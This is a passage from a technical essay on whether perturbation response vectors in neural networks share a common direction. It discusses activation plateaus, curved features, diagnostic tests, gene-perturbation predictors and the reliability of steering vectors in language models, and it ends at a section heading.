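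For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in" instead, the curve was flat, jumped, and was flat again. For two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activations fall into stable regions, within which the output hardly changes, and that similar prompts tend to share a region. But they divided each curve by its final value, so a nearly straight curve may represent a very small movement.

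Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump became sharper with model size and with training, and untrained models gave nearly straight lines. Models therefore acquire plateaus in training. Gemma models were an exception in these tests, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models with a different method.

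They rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded the angle at which the activation near the end of the model had moved more than a threshold distance. They did this for directions that represent concepts, such as gender and wealth, and for mixtures of two such directions. If the response were linear, its squared length would be a quadratic function of the perturbation, and the points at which it crossed the threshold would form an ellipse. They fitted the more general curve

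|a|ᵖ + |b|ᵖ = 1

where a and b are the amounts of the two directions, each divided by the amount that crosses the threshold alone. An exponent p of 2 gives an ellipse. They found about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. The difference is small in practice. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture has to go only about 5% further than it would on an ellipse. An ellipse tilted relative to the two directions would also delay some mixtures, so a single pair is weak evidence, but the comparison with random directions makes the overall pattern more convincing.

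Averaging over examples can hide thresholds. Suppose that each example stays still until the perturbation passes that example's own threshold, and that all examples then move by the same vector v. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a fraction s of the examples have moved at strength s. The mean response is then sv, which is proportional to the strength even though no single example responds proportionally. A fixed shift captures a fraction s of the squared length of the responses, or 20% at a strength of 0.2 and 100% at full strength. Low agreement under a weak perturbation could therefore mean that most examples have not crossed their thresholds yet. Measuring the same examples at several strengths would test this.

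It is unclear how much of this applies to response vectors. The plateau experiments and the forum test push activations to points that real inputs may never produce, whereas editing a sentence moves the activation from one point produced by a real input to another. Neither of the two 2026 studies, a preprint and a forum post, is peer reviewed.

### Features on curves

Some concepts have a natural scale even in text, and the model may arrange their values along a curve. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, which break each activation into a few directions from a large learned collection. By grouping similar directions, they found that the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order, and so do the months. They then changed the activations on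 these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the models use them for arithmetic with days and months.

Engels and colleagues clarify that such a feature is linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane, and nonlinear in the sense that it does not lie on one line. Both halves matter here. Suppose the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and the perturbation replaces the day in a sentence with a later one:

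| Days later | Length of the response | Turn relative to the one-day response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0° |
| 2 | 1.56 | 26° |
| 3 | 1.95 | 51° |
| 4 | 1.95 | 77° |
| 7 | 0.00 | undefined |

The response is far from proportional to the number of days moved. Moving two days produces a response 1.8 times as long as moving one day, moving three days and moving four days produce responses of equal length, and moving a whole week produces no response. But for any fixed number of days, one rotation predicts every response exactly, as on the circle in the previous section.

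A curve also makes straight-line interpolation unreliable. Halfway along the line from Monday to Thursday, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre of the circle, where no day is represented. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar problem in a language model's predictions of numbers. The activations for bell-shaped predictions trace a curve as the mean changes. Moving in a straight line from the activation for a mean of 300 towards the one for 700 made the predictions much too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Following the curve kept the spread close to its original value.

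A smooth curve drawn through a handful of points may still pass through activations that the model never uses. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on the circle of days, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved the activation around the circle at layer 2 in equal steps and found that the output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. They also computed the Jacobian of a late layer with respect to the layer-2 activation. Its size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) had seven low points, one at each day. The output changed more smoothly when they moved the activation around the circle at layer 28, close to the output. The plateaus near each day therefore seem to arise between layers 2 and 28.

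Engels and colleagues suggested that positions between two days represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found that early hours do shift a day's activation towards the previous day, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation around the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, but an equally long push along the off-circle part of the difference between early and late activations changed it by one to two hours.

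They also recorded the activations for tens of thousands of web excerpts that ended in the name of a day. The activations clustered at the seven days, with almost none on the arcs between them. So for edits to real sentences, the shape of the circle determines the direction of each response, and the model's behavior between the clusters matters mainly when someone moves activations there directly.

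## Telling the explanations apart

Noise, dependence on the starting point, a linear map and a curved response can each leave response vectors with a mean cosine of about one third to their mean. The cosine alone cannot separate them, but an experimenter can, with six steps in this order:

1. Measure the same examples again, to find how much of each response repeats.
2. Fit the direction on some examples and score it on others.
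3. Compare true pairs with shuffled pairs.
4. Vary the size of the perturbation on the same examples.
5. Fit on one regime and test on another.
6. Fit richer models one at a time, and keep only the gains that survive on held-out examples.

Repetition comes first because it fixes the best score that any later model could reach.

### Three datasets with the same cosine

Three invented datasets illustrate the steps. In each, the embeddings have 768 dimensions, the mean response has length 1, and the average squared length of a response is about 9.

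- The noisy dataset is the earlier worked example, in which every example moves by the same unit vector v and each coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.
- In the grouped dataset, the examples fall into nine equal groups. Each group moves 3 units in its own direction, and the nine directions are mutually perpendicular.
- In the turning dataset, the response is v + √8 (cos φ · p + sin φ · q), where v, p and q are perpendicular unit vectors. The angle φ makes one full turn as the starting embedding goes from 0 to 1 along some axis, t.

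| Measurement | Noisy | Grouped | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine with the mean response | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mean pairwise cosine | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Cosine of one example with itself, measured twice | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean cosine with the mean at half strength | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mean cosine with the mean at double strength | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cosine between the mean responses of two regimes | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.79 to −0.72 |

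Changing the strength scales the true response in all three datasets. The last row uses regimes of 100 examples each. These are arbitrary sets of examples in the noisy dataset, the nine groups in the grouped dataset, and nine equal slices of the axis t in the turning dataset.

### Repeating, holding out and shuffling

Let d_i and d_i′ be two independent measurements of the same example's response. The share of squared length that repeats is

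mean (d_i · d_i′) / mean |d_i|²

and no model can capture more than that. In the noisy dataset the share is 0.12. A fixed shift also captures 0.12, so nothing remains to explain. In the other two datasets everything repeats, and the fixed shift leaves 89% of the squared length unexplained.

Repeated measurements can also separate real directions from noise. *Unveiling the intrinsic dynamics of biological and artificial neural networks* (2023) describes cross-validated principal component analysis, a method for recordings of neurons that measures the variance shared by two presentations of the same images. By one estimate, half the variance in the visual cortex is unrelated to the image shown, and ordinary principal component analysis cannot separate that half from the rest. Applied to uncentred responses, the same approach would find repeatable movement only along v in the noisy dataset,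 although single measurements vary in all 768 dimensions.

Holding out examples corrects the score for overfitting but does not distinguish the three datasets. A shift fitted to 10 examples captures about 20% of those examples' squared length and 2% to 3% of the squared length of new ones. With 100 examples, the figures are 12% and 10%. The results are nearly the same in all three datasets because a mean estimated from a random sample has the same sampling error whether the scatter around it is noise or repeatable movement.

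Shuffling the pairs doesn't separate the explanations either. If the starting embeddings have a total variance of 25 and their scatter is unrelated to the responses, matching each original with another example's perturbed version cuts the mean pairwise cosine from 0.11 to about 0.02 in every dataset. The shuffled comparison instead guards against agreement that comes only from the distance between two classes of embeddings.

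### Changing the size on the same examples

In the noisy dataset, agreement rises with the strength of the perturbation, while in the other two it stays at 0.33. This test is easy to run when the perturbation's strength can be adjusted, and it provides a second way to check for noise that doesn't require repeating the measurement exactly.

It also detects a fourth case, in which every example follows the same curve as the perturbation grows, but the experimenter gave different examples different strengths, perhaps without knowing it. The responses then point in different directions, each repeats perfectly, and the starting embedding does not predict which way an example will go. At equal strength, the responses all agree. A curve in a plane would have to turn the response through about 260 degrees between the weakest and strongest perturbations to bring the mean cosine down to one third,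 so mild curvature alone cannot explain agreement that low.

When the experimenter cannot set the perturbation size, the next best option is to compare examples of similar size. *Beyond Perturbation Magnitude* did this and showed that distance alone could not order the responses to blur and noise, though it explained much of their overall spread.

A rank correlation can stay near 1 even when a response is nonlinear, because it depends on the order of the effects and not their size. *Compact but Moving* (2026) studied recurrent world models, networks that carry a memory from step to step while predicting an environment. A local linear approximation ranked the effects of a fixed set of perturbations almost perfectly, with median rank correlations above 0.999. But when the paper replaced part of the internal state at full strength, a separate linear approximation, taken at the unaltered state,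 left a substantial residual in two of the three trained models.

### Fitting on one regime and testing on another

The three datasets differ most clearly in the cosines between their regimes' mean responses. In the noisy dataset, any two regimes have nearly the same mean response. In the grouped dataset, the mean responses are unrelated. In the turning dataset, the cosine is 0.79 between neighbouring slices, 0.27 between slices two apart, −0.33 for three apart, and −0.72 for four apart. This smooth decline with distance indicates a direction that turns gradually, and averaging over all pairs of regimes would hide it.

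Raw cross-regime scores must be divided by the score of the evaluated regime's own direction. In the masked autoencoder that Sonthalia and colleagues tested, the clean-to-dirty direction from kitchens scored 0.57 on rooms, while the rooms' own direction scored 0.65. The ratio is 0.88 in both this comparison and the reverse, so the two regimes nearly share a direction.

Varying the neighbourhood size can help separate the explanations without defining regimes by hand. Rahman and colleagues repeated their local analysis of satellite embeddings around 10,000 locations with neighbourhoods of 20, 100, 500 and 2,000 points, to look for the scale at which local axes line up with global ones. In a similar analysis of response vectors, agreement that rises steadily as the neighbourhood shrinks would suggest a direction that changes gradually, while agreement that jumps at some scale would suggest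 separate groups.

A failed transfer is informative only if the response is reproducible. Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, used a screen that switched on 1,833 genes, one at a time, in two types of human cell. They split the guides for each gene into two sets and checked whether the response from one set could identify the same gene among the responses from the other.

| The response identifies the gene within | Genes | Also identified across cell types |
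|---|---|---|
| Both cell types | 33 | 25 |
| One cell type | 80 | 24 |
| Neither | 1,720 | 8 |

Nearly all the genes that failed to transfer between cell types had not repeated within at least one of them. Only eight genes repeated within both types and still failed to transfer, so those eight are the candidates for a real difference between the cell types.

A successful transfer also needs a control, which is to run the same test on an untrained copy of the encoder. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) tested whether linear structure carries over between two drawing styles. An untrained CLIP encoder scored 0.31, almost as high as the trained one at 0.34, and an untrained ResNet-50 beat its trained counterpart. The embeddings of these untrained networks vary along only two to four effective dimensions, so almost anything fitted in one style lines up with the other.

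### Adding freedom one step at a time

The last step fits models in order of richness. The table gives the share of squared length that each model captures on new examples, assuming plenty of training data.

| Model | What it needs for a new example | Noisy | Grouped | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shift | nothing | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Line through the mean, free length | one number | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
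| Best line, free length | one number | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Best three directions | three numbers | 0.12 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Best nine directions | nine numbers | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Affine map | the starting embedding | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Local or nonlinear predictor | the starting embedding | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the noisy dataset, the fixed shift already reaches the ceiling, so the other models gain only from noise that happens to lie along the extra directions.

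In the turning dataset, "the main direction" could mean the mean response, v, or the top singular vector. The line through v captures 11%. The top singular vector captures 44%, but it lies in the plane of p and q, at right angles to v, so using it as "the direction of the perturbation" would miss the average response. Half the examples move forwards along it and half backwards. Every line in that plane captures the same 44%, so two halves of the data would give different top singular vectors.

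The rows with free lengths describe the held-out response rather than predict it, because they take the lengths from that response. They set an upper limit on how well any predictor can do if its output stays within those directions. The last two rows get the lengths from the starting embedding instead.

The affine map captures everything in the grouped dataset if each group's starting embeddings cluster tightly in their own place. In the turning dataset it fits only part of the turn. (If φ were the angle of the starting embedding around a circle, the affine map would fit exactly.)

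Leaving out a whole regime tests whether the responses follow a rule that extends to new inputs or are just a list of separate directions. A shift fitted to eight of the nine groups scores −0.13 on the ninth. An affine map does no better than zero, because its predictions are all combinations of the eight directions it was fitted to, and the ninth is perpendicular to them all. In the turning dataset, a local predictor that interpolates across a missing slice captures more than 99% of the squared length there.

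*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) predicted the embedding of a compound from the embeddings of its words. Across three modern encoders, adding the word vectors gave a mean cosine of 0.772 with the true embedding, and ridge regression gave 0.868. A small neural network generally had lower cosines than ridge regression, so the nonlinear step did not help. Part of ridge regression's gain over addition may come from learning what all compound embeddings have in common, which plain addition cannot do.

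Each step also needs a version fitted to shuffled pairs. *DuoJEPA* (2026) translates between embeddings of X-rays and embeddings of radiology reports. It compared a rotation with one scale factor, the same kind of map fitted to shuffled pairs, and an unconstrained ridge map, all scored on new pairs. The ridge map did at most marginally better than the rotation, so most of the linear relation between the two spaces is a rotation.

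### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Same example, measured twice | Larger or smaller perturbation | Direction from another regime | First model that gains on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction plus noise | Agrees no better than two different examples | Agreement rises with size | Works as well as the regime's own, given enough examples | None beyond the fixed shift |
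| A separate direction for each regime | Agrees | Agreement stays the same | Fails | One shift per regime, or an affine map; both fail on a new regime |
| One affine map | Agrees | Depends on how the map changes with size | Fails, but a map fitted to other regimes works | Affine map |
| A direction that turns gradually | Agrees | Stays the same for small changes | Works for neighbours, fails at a distance | Local or nonlinear predictor |
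| Curved response, unequal sizes | Agrees | Direction turns | Works at equal size | One shift for each size |

### Where the tests fail

With few examples per regime, noise makes a single shared direction look like separate directions. In the noisy dataset, the mean responses of two regimes have an expected cosine of 0.93 with 100 examples each, 0.57 with 10 and 0.39 with 5. Comparing two halves of the same regime tests for this. If they agree no better than halves of different regimes, there is no evidence that the regimes differ.

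When repeated measurements share an error, noise looks like signal. Sharma and Zelezniak found that using the same guides on both sides of their comparison would have overstated identification across cell types about fourfold. For the same reason, they used separate halves of the control cells when comparing predicted with measured responses.

Imperfect pairs are a more serious problem. If mismatched photographs caused the scatter in the noisy dataset, a frozen encoder would reproduce that scatter, and the dataset would pass the first test with a cosine of 1.00. The mismatch is detectable because no model based on the starting embedding predicts the scatter.

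Even that check can mislead, because a mismatched response contains the starting embedding with a minus sign. With completely shuffled pairs and the variance of 25 used earlier, an affine map captures 26/59, or 44%, of the responses' squared length on new examples simply by subtracting each starting embedding from the average endpoint. A noisy original embedding causes a smaller version of the same problem, since its error enters both the predictor and, with the opposite sign, the response. Experimenters can avoid most of this problem by using one measurement of the original embedding to predict and another to compute the response, and by adding to the comparison a model that sends every example to the average perturbed embedding.

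Several explanations are usually true at once, so the tests measure how much each contributes. Suppose a displacement has a squared length of 9, with 1 unit from a common shift, 4 from directions specific to each regime and 4 from noise. Repeats of the same example have a cosine of 5/9, as do two examples from the same regime, while examples from different regimes have a cosine of 1/9. Using a separate shift for each regime therefore reaches the ceiling set by noise. The common shift's share is 1/9, the regime-specific share is 5/9 − 1/9 = 4/9, and the noise share is 1 − 5/9 = 4/9.

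No analysis can separate two explanations if the design of the dataset confounds them. For example, if all the carpets in a dataset are dirtier than the kitchens, the effect of the regime (carpet or kitchen) can't be distinguished from the effect of the size (how dirty it is). Separating them would require new data with lightly and heavily soiled examples of both.

### Low-rank models of cell responses

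Researchers who predict the effects of genetic perturbations have compared these models most thoroughly. Their examples are usually different perturbations, as in Gao's screens, so a fixed shift predicts the same change whichever gene is perturbed.

Simple models set a high bar. On ten datasets, *Systema* found that predicting the average profile of all perturbed cells did about as well as three established predictors. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep learning models with deliberately simple ones and found that none of the seven came out ahead. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* gives the formula of their linear baseline:

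X ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

X holds the average expression of each gene under each perturbation. G and P hold short numerical descriptions of the genes and perturbations, W is the fitted matrix, and b is a constant offset. If each gene's description has k numbers, every predicted change from b is a combination of only k directions, the columns of G.

Sharma and Zelezniak tested how many directions such a model needs when it moves to a new cell line. The simplest option assumes that silencing a gene has the same effect in the new line as its average effect in the others. COMPASS, an earlier method, gives each cell line one direction. Each perturbation moves the cells along that direction by its own amount, and the model adds a remainder that is the same in every line. Sharma and Zelezniak's model, BiPert, gives each perturbation a short code and each cell line one direction for each number in the code.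 With 50 directions and fitted to most of the perturbations in the new line, BiPert reached a correlation of 0.47 between predicted and measured changes, compared with 0.38 for COMPASS.

The ranking depends on how many perturbations the experimenter has already measured in the new line. This comparison used 30 directions, and BiPert-FS is a variant that only corrects the average of the other lines:

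| Model | 10 measured | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other lines | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| COMPASS | 0.322 | 0.355 | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| BiPert-FS | 0.355 | 0.361 | 0.362 | 0.366 |
| BiPert | 0.332 | 0.351 | 0.369 | 0.395 |

The full set of directions gains almost nothing with 10 measured perturbations and the most with 100. Scores vary by about 0.012 between random splits, so no option is clearly best in the middle columns. An experimenter with only 10 measurements could easily conclude that there is only one direction per cell line.

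### A decoder that works through a few directions

*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* applied the comparison inside deep predictors, which pair a frozen cell encoder with a trained decoder. The decoder receives 64 control cells and a learned vector for the silenced gene, and predicts the cells after silencing. The study covered three encoders and four human cell lines. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured changes across 2,000 genes, averaged over perturbations that the decoder had not been trained on in that cell line.

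| Encoder | Full decoder | First layer cut to one direction per perturbation | Ridge regression | Full decoder, unfamiliar responses | Ridge regression, unfamiliar responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-600M | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.377 | 0.093 | 0.148 |
| Tahoe-x1 | 0.438 | 0.435 | 0.398 | 0.140 | 0.159 |
| scGPT | 0.337 | 0.265 | 0.367 | 0.071 | 0.140 |

Always predicting the mean training response scored 0.257 overall and 0.073 on unfamiliar responses (those with a cosine below 0.5 to every training response). Ridge regression's gain over a fixed shift holds on held-out data with every encoder. The deep decoder's further gain holds only with Tahoe-x1, where it is significant in all four cell lines. On unfamiliar responses, ridge regression beats the full decoder every time, though both predict poorly.

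Ridge regression depends on the decoder here, because its only input that identifies the silenced gene is the vector that the decoder learned for that gene during training. The comparison therefore shows that most of the decoder's later computation adds little, but it doesn't show that deep training was unnecessary.

The best decoder also scores well below the limit, at just under 0.47, while a perfect prediction could reach about 0.80. Two estimates of the same measured response, each from half the cells, had an average correlation of 0.47. The study scores predictions against the average over all the cells, so the limit is higher than that. The Spearman–Brown correction turns 0.47 into 0.64, and the limit is the square root, √0.64 = 0.80.

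To find how many directions the decoder uses, the study projected the output of its first attention layer onto a few directions shared by all perturbations, estimated from training data. Between 4 and 32 of the 328 dimensions were enough to keep the score within 0.02 of the original, but the same number of random directions was not. The decoder identifies the gene from the direction rather than the length. Setting the length to its average over all perturbations changed the score by at most 0.014 with the SE-600M and Tahoe-x1 encoders. The study also swapped directions between perturbations that the decoder predicted well but that had dissimilar responses. The prediction then moved closer to the measured response of the perturbation that supplied the direction in 66 of 73 pairs with Tahoe-x1 and in all 24 with SE-600M.

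The measured responses need more directions than the decoder uses. The best single direction, scaled separately for each perturbation, reached correlations of only 0.29 to 0.57, depending on the cell line, while sixteen directions reached 0.59 to 0.74. These figures are optimistic because the study fitted the directions to the same responses it scored. The decoder's low rank comes at least partly from its design. For each perturbation, its first layer adds nearly the same vector to all 64 cells, and it did so even before training, when its weights were random. The decoder's uniform shifts are therefore not evidence that real cells respond uniformly.

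The directions mostly do not carry over between cell lines. The study replaced each perturbation's direction with the one that a decoder for another cell line used for the same gene, and recorded the change in the score:

| Encoder | HepG2 | Jurkat | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-600M | −0.139 | −0.112 | −0.117 | −0.008 |
| Tahoe-x1 | −0.208 | −0.159 | −0.164 | −0.226 |
| scGPT | −0.057 | −0.073 | −0.082 | −0.007 |

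RPE1 is an exception with two of the three encoders. Its measured responses are also the closest to a single direction, with a correlation of 0.57. A direction from elsewhere may do less harm in RPE1 because most of its perturbations have similar effects.

Some of the loss in the other cell lines may come from differences between the decoders rather than the cells. Two decoders trained separately can represent the same response along different internal axes, and a direction moved between them would then fail even if both cell lines responded identically. The study checked its replacement procedure with directions from the same cell line and found almost no change, but if that check reused the same trained decoder, as the description suggests, it cannot rule this out. Training a second decoder for the same cell line and swapping directions between the two would test this explanation.

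## What low agreement implies for steering a model

The decoder experiments changed a direction inside a trained network and recorded how its predictions moved. Steering makes the same kind of change to a language model to control its output. An engineer adds one vector to the activations for every input, so if the response vectors it was derived from point in different directions, its effect may vary from one input to the next.

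### One vector for every input

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, gives the example of a question that offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, as options A and B. The target behaviour is a preference for small immediate rewards, so the matching answer is the letter beside "10 dollars right now". The experimenter runs the model on this question twice, once with the matching letter appended and once with the other letter, and each time records the activation at the letter's position after layer 13 of 32, a vector of 4,096 numbers. The input perturbation is the swap of one letter for the other, and the difference between the two vectors is the question's response vector.

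The steering vector, s, is the mean of these differences over many questions. The engineer adds λs at layer 13 at every generation step, usually with λ = 1.

Steering adds the same shift, λs, to every input's activation. To first order, this changes the output for input j by λ g_j · s, where g_j is the gradient of the output at that input's activation. Agreement between the training differences measures how well s describes them, but not how g_j varies between new inputs. Even if the training differences were identical, steering with s could therefore move the output the wrong way for some inputs.

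### A third of inputs move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors in 2024 on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat. According to Braun's thesis, the effect varied greatly between inputs, and for a substantial share of them it was the opposite of the one intended. Part of the variation came from the models' preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even when the training data was balanced. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other. The vectors worked less well when the test prompts contained extra instructions for or against the behaviour.

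*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) examines why steering is unreliable. The study steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about the behaviour and attitudes of AI assistants, with 1,000 questions each. For each dataset, the researchers built a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. They measured the model's raw score for the matching answer minus its raw score for the other answer. The effect of steering on a question is the change in that difference, and a question is "anti-steerable" if the change is negative.

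Steering vectors built from each of seven types of prompt raised the average score difference, but they also moved between 29% and 43% of the questions the wrong way. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. A random vector should move about half the questions the wrong way, so in the worst datasets the steering vector did no better than chance at moving questions the right way.

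The average effect can be positive even when steering has a negative effect on many questions. If the effects were normally distributed, a third of them would be negative if the average were 0.43 standard deviations above zero, and 3% if it were 1.9. The 29% to 43% range also includes questions with very small changes, so it is not the share of questions on which steering changed the answer.

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. Tan found that two models struggled with the same behaviours, which suggests that the datasets matter more than the model, but both models date from 2023. The 2026 studies described below use newer models, up to Qwen3 from 2025, but they mainly compare average scores, so they do not show whether the link between agreement and reliability holds for newer models.

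### Agreement and separability across 36 behaviours

Braun and colleagues measured agreement by A, the mean cosine between the training differences and the steering vector. In the six datasets that were easiest to steer, most differences pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector. In the six hardest, the differences were scattered, and some were at right angles to the vector. Datasets with higher agreement tended to have larger steering effects and fewer questions that steering moved the wrong way.

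They also projected the activations onto the line through the means of the two groups, matching and non-matching, and measured how well the groups separated along it:

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

The numerator is the distance between the two groups' means on the line, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations along it. With means at 1 and −1 and standard deviations of 0.5, d′ is 4, and a threshold halfway between the means would classify about 98% of normally distributed activations correctly. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1 and the threshold would classify about 69% correctly. Datasets with higher d′ were also easier to steer.

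These two measures can disagree because d′ depends on how widely the starting points scatter and A does not. A linear probe can fail on identical responses for the same reason. In Braun's data the two measures correlated, and the paper's text gives the direction of all these correlations but not their size.

### From disagreement to a nonlinear representation

Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when a coherent direction does not represent the target behaviour. Braun's thesis goes further and attributes the unreliability to a mismatch between a simple linear shift and behaviours that the model often represents nonlinearly. The argument has three steps:

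1. In some datasets, the training differences point in many directions.
2. Those are the datasets in which steering is unreliable.
3. Therefore, the model does not represent those behaviours by one direction, and may represent them nonlinearly.

The training differences have low agreement with one another. Measurement noise is an unlikely cause, because a frozen model returns nearly the same activations every time. Their average is still well estimated, since vectors built from different random draws of 200 to 500 questions had cosines above 0.99 with one another. Averages can be this stable even when agreement is low. For independent draws of 250 responses of equal length, a cosine of 0.99 between the two averages requires a mean pairwise cosine of only about 0.28, and less if the draws overlap.

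The answer letters are a more serious problem. The two runs on a question differ in one letter, so each difference contains a component for "B instead of A" or the reverse, depending on which letter matches the behaviour. If the horizontal axis represents the behaviour and the vertical axis the letter, the difference might be (b, 3.6) when B matches and (b, −2.4) when A matches. The vertical components differ in size because the model reacts more strongly to B. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the differences average to a steering vector of (b, 0.6).

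Now suppose that steering changes the score difference by the vector's behaviour component, plus its letter component if the matching answer is B, or minus it if the matching answer is A:

| | Strong behaviour, b = 1 | Weak behaviour, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine with the steering vector | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Effect when B matches | +1.6 | +0.9 |
| Effect when A matches | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Share of questions moved the wrong way | 0% | 50% |

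In both columns, the model represents the behaviour by exactly one direction, the horizontal axis. The training differences still point in different directions, and steering is unreliable for the dataset with lower agreement. Datasets that differed only in b would therefore reproduce the correlation in Braun's data.

The example above is invented, and some evidence suggests that letters are not the whole explanation. Three of the seven prompt types appended no answer. They instead used instructions or worked examples to encourage or discourage the behaviour, and recorded the activation at the end of the prompt. Vectors from these prompts were no more reliable than the others. However, Braun and colleagues measured agreement only for the simplest prompt type that appended a letter, so the letters may confound the link between agreement and reliability. Computing agreement separately for questions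 whose matching answer is A and questions whose matching answer is B would test for this. In the example, agreement within each group is 1.

**Low agreement is correlated with unreliable steering.** The correlation is across datasets, which differ in many ways, including the length of the steering vector. With λ = 1, a dataset with a longer mean difference is steered more strongly. If the individual differences scatter equally in all datasets, it also has higher agreement, for the same reason that coherence followed effect size in single cells. Some of the correlation between agreement and the size of the steering effect therefore comes from vector length. Rescaling all the vectors to one length would remove that part.

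The length of s cannot explain the share of questions that moved the wrong way, because to first order doubling s doubles every effect without changing its sign. But a correlation across datasets doesn't show that the questions with unusual differences are the ones that steering pushes the wrong way. An experimenter could test this within each dataset by measuring the response vectors of the 500 test questions and checking whether those with a low cosine to s are the anti-steerable ones.

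Even if the first two steps hold, it doesn't follow that no direction represents the behaviour. Those steps concern the mean difference, and some other fixed vector might work better. Braun compared vectors built for the same behaviour from different types of prompt. Their cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet none of the types clearly steered better than the others. The lowest cosines were between vectors recorded at an appended answer and vectors recorded at the end of a prompt without one, where the model is about to produce a different token.

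Such different vectors may perform alike because they share a useful component. For example, two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 can each have a cosine of 0.26 with the same useful direction, while the rest of each vector is specific to its prompt format. Alternatively, several unrelated directions may lead to the same answers. Removing the shared component from each vector and steering with the remainder would distinguish these explanations. Either way, testing one vector cannot show that a behaviour has a unique direction or that it has none.

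Disagreement also doesn't imply nonlinearity. Questions may fall into groups with a direction each, or a single affine map may send every activation a different way. Braun and colleagues did not test affine steering and say they are unsure whether their results extend to it. The thesis lists further possible causes:

- The push may take activations outside the range that later layers encountered in training.
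- The vector may be entangled with other features and change those too.
- The strength needed may differ between inputs, as it would if activations sat on plateaus with different thresholds.
- The geometry may change with the context.

An appendix to the 2025 paper concludes, more cautiously than the thesis, that either the model does not consistently represent the behaviour by a simple direction, or the training data do not produce differences that point along it. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

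For Llama 2 7B Chat on these datasets, low agreement between the training differences predicts that their mean will steer unreliably. Anyone can compute this agreement before steering, so it can serve as a practical warning. To show that no fixed vector would work, an experimenter would have to optimise one directly for its effect on many inputs, then check whether it still pushes a large share of new inputs the wrong way.

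### Geometric stability and steerability

Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, asked which sentence encoders are easy to steer, rather than which behaviours. His main predictor, supervised stability, uses sentences with labels such as "positive" and "negative". It is the rank correlation, across all pairs of sentences, between their cosine distance and whether their labels differ. A high value means that sentences with the same label lie closer together.

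To measure steerability, Raju trained a logistic regression on separate sentences. He then moved the test embeddings along its weight vector by up to 2 units in either direction and recorded the largest fall in the classifier's accuracy. These are the rank correlations with steerability across encoders:

| Task | Encoders | Stability with labels | Fisher discriminant | Stability without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
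| Artificial sentiment sentences | 69 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (SST-2) | 35 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 35 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

The version without labels, Raju's split-coordinate measure described earlier, has no statistically significant correlations on either real task. Raju's explanation is that the artificial sentences come from a small grammar and differ mainly in sentiment, so any consistent structure in their embeddings is likely to reflect sentiment. Sentiment accounts for only a small part of the variation in real text, so an embedding can be consistent overall without organising that part well.

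The high correlations are less impressive than they look because the steerability measure has a ceiling. In a balanced task with two labels, a push that puts every sentence on the same side of the boundary leaves the classifier at 50% accuracy. A classifier that starts at 80% can therefore lose at most about 30 points, and one that starts at 95% can lose about 45. Encoders that separate the labels well can lose more accuracy, so almost any measure of label separation should predict this measure of steerability. The Fisher discriminant, a standard measure of separation, predicts it nearly as well.

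Raju controlled for the Fisher discriminant and another separation score, and partial correlations of 0.62 to 0.76 remained. However, neither control is the classifier's own accuracy, which sets the ceiling. MNLI also has the highest correlation of any task, even though moving along the classifier's direction reduced accuracy only 1.3 times as much as moving along random directions. Much of what the predictor tracks there seems to have little to do with the steering direction.

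The experiment also generates no text. It moves an embedding along a direction and then classifies it along that same direction. Raju notes that the hidden states of language models have yet to be tested during generation. His results therefore support Braun's finding on separability, but in a setting where it is almost bound to hold, and they do not test whether response vectors agree.

### Letting the push depend on the input

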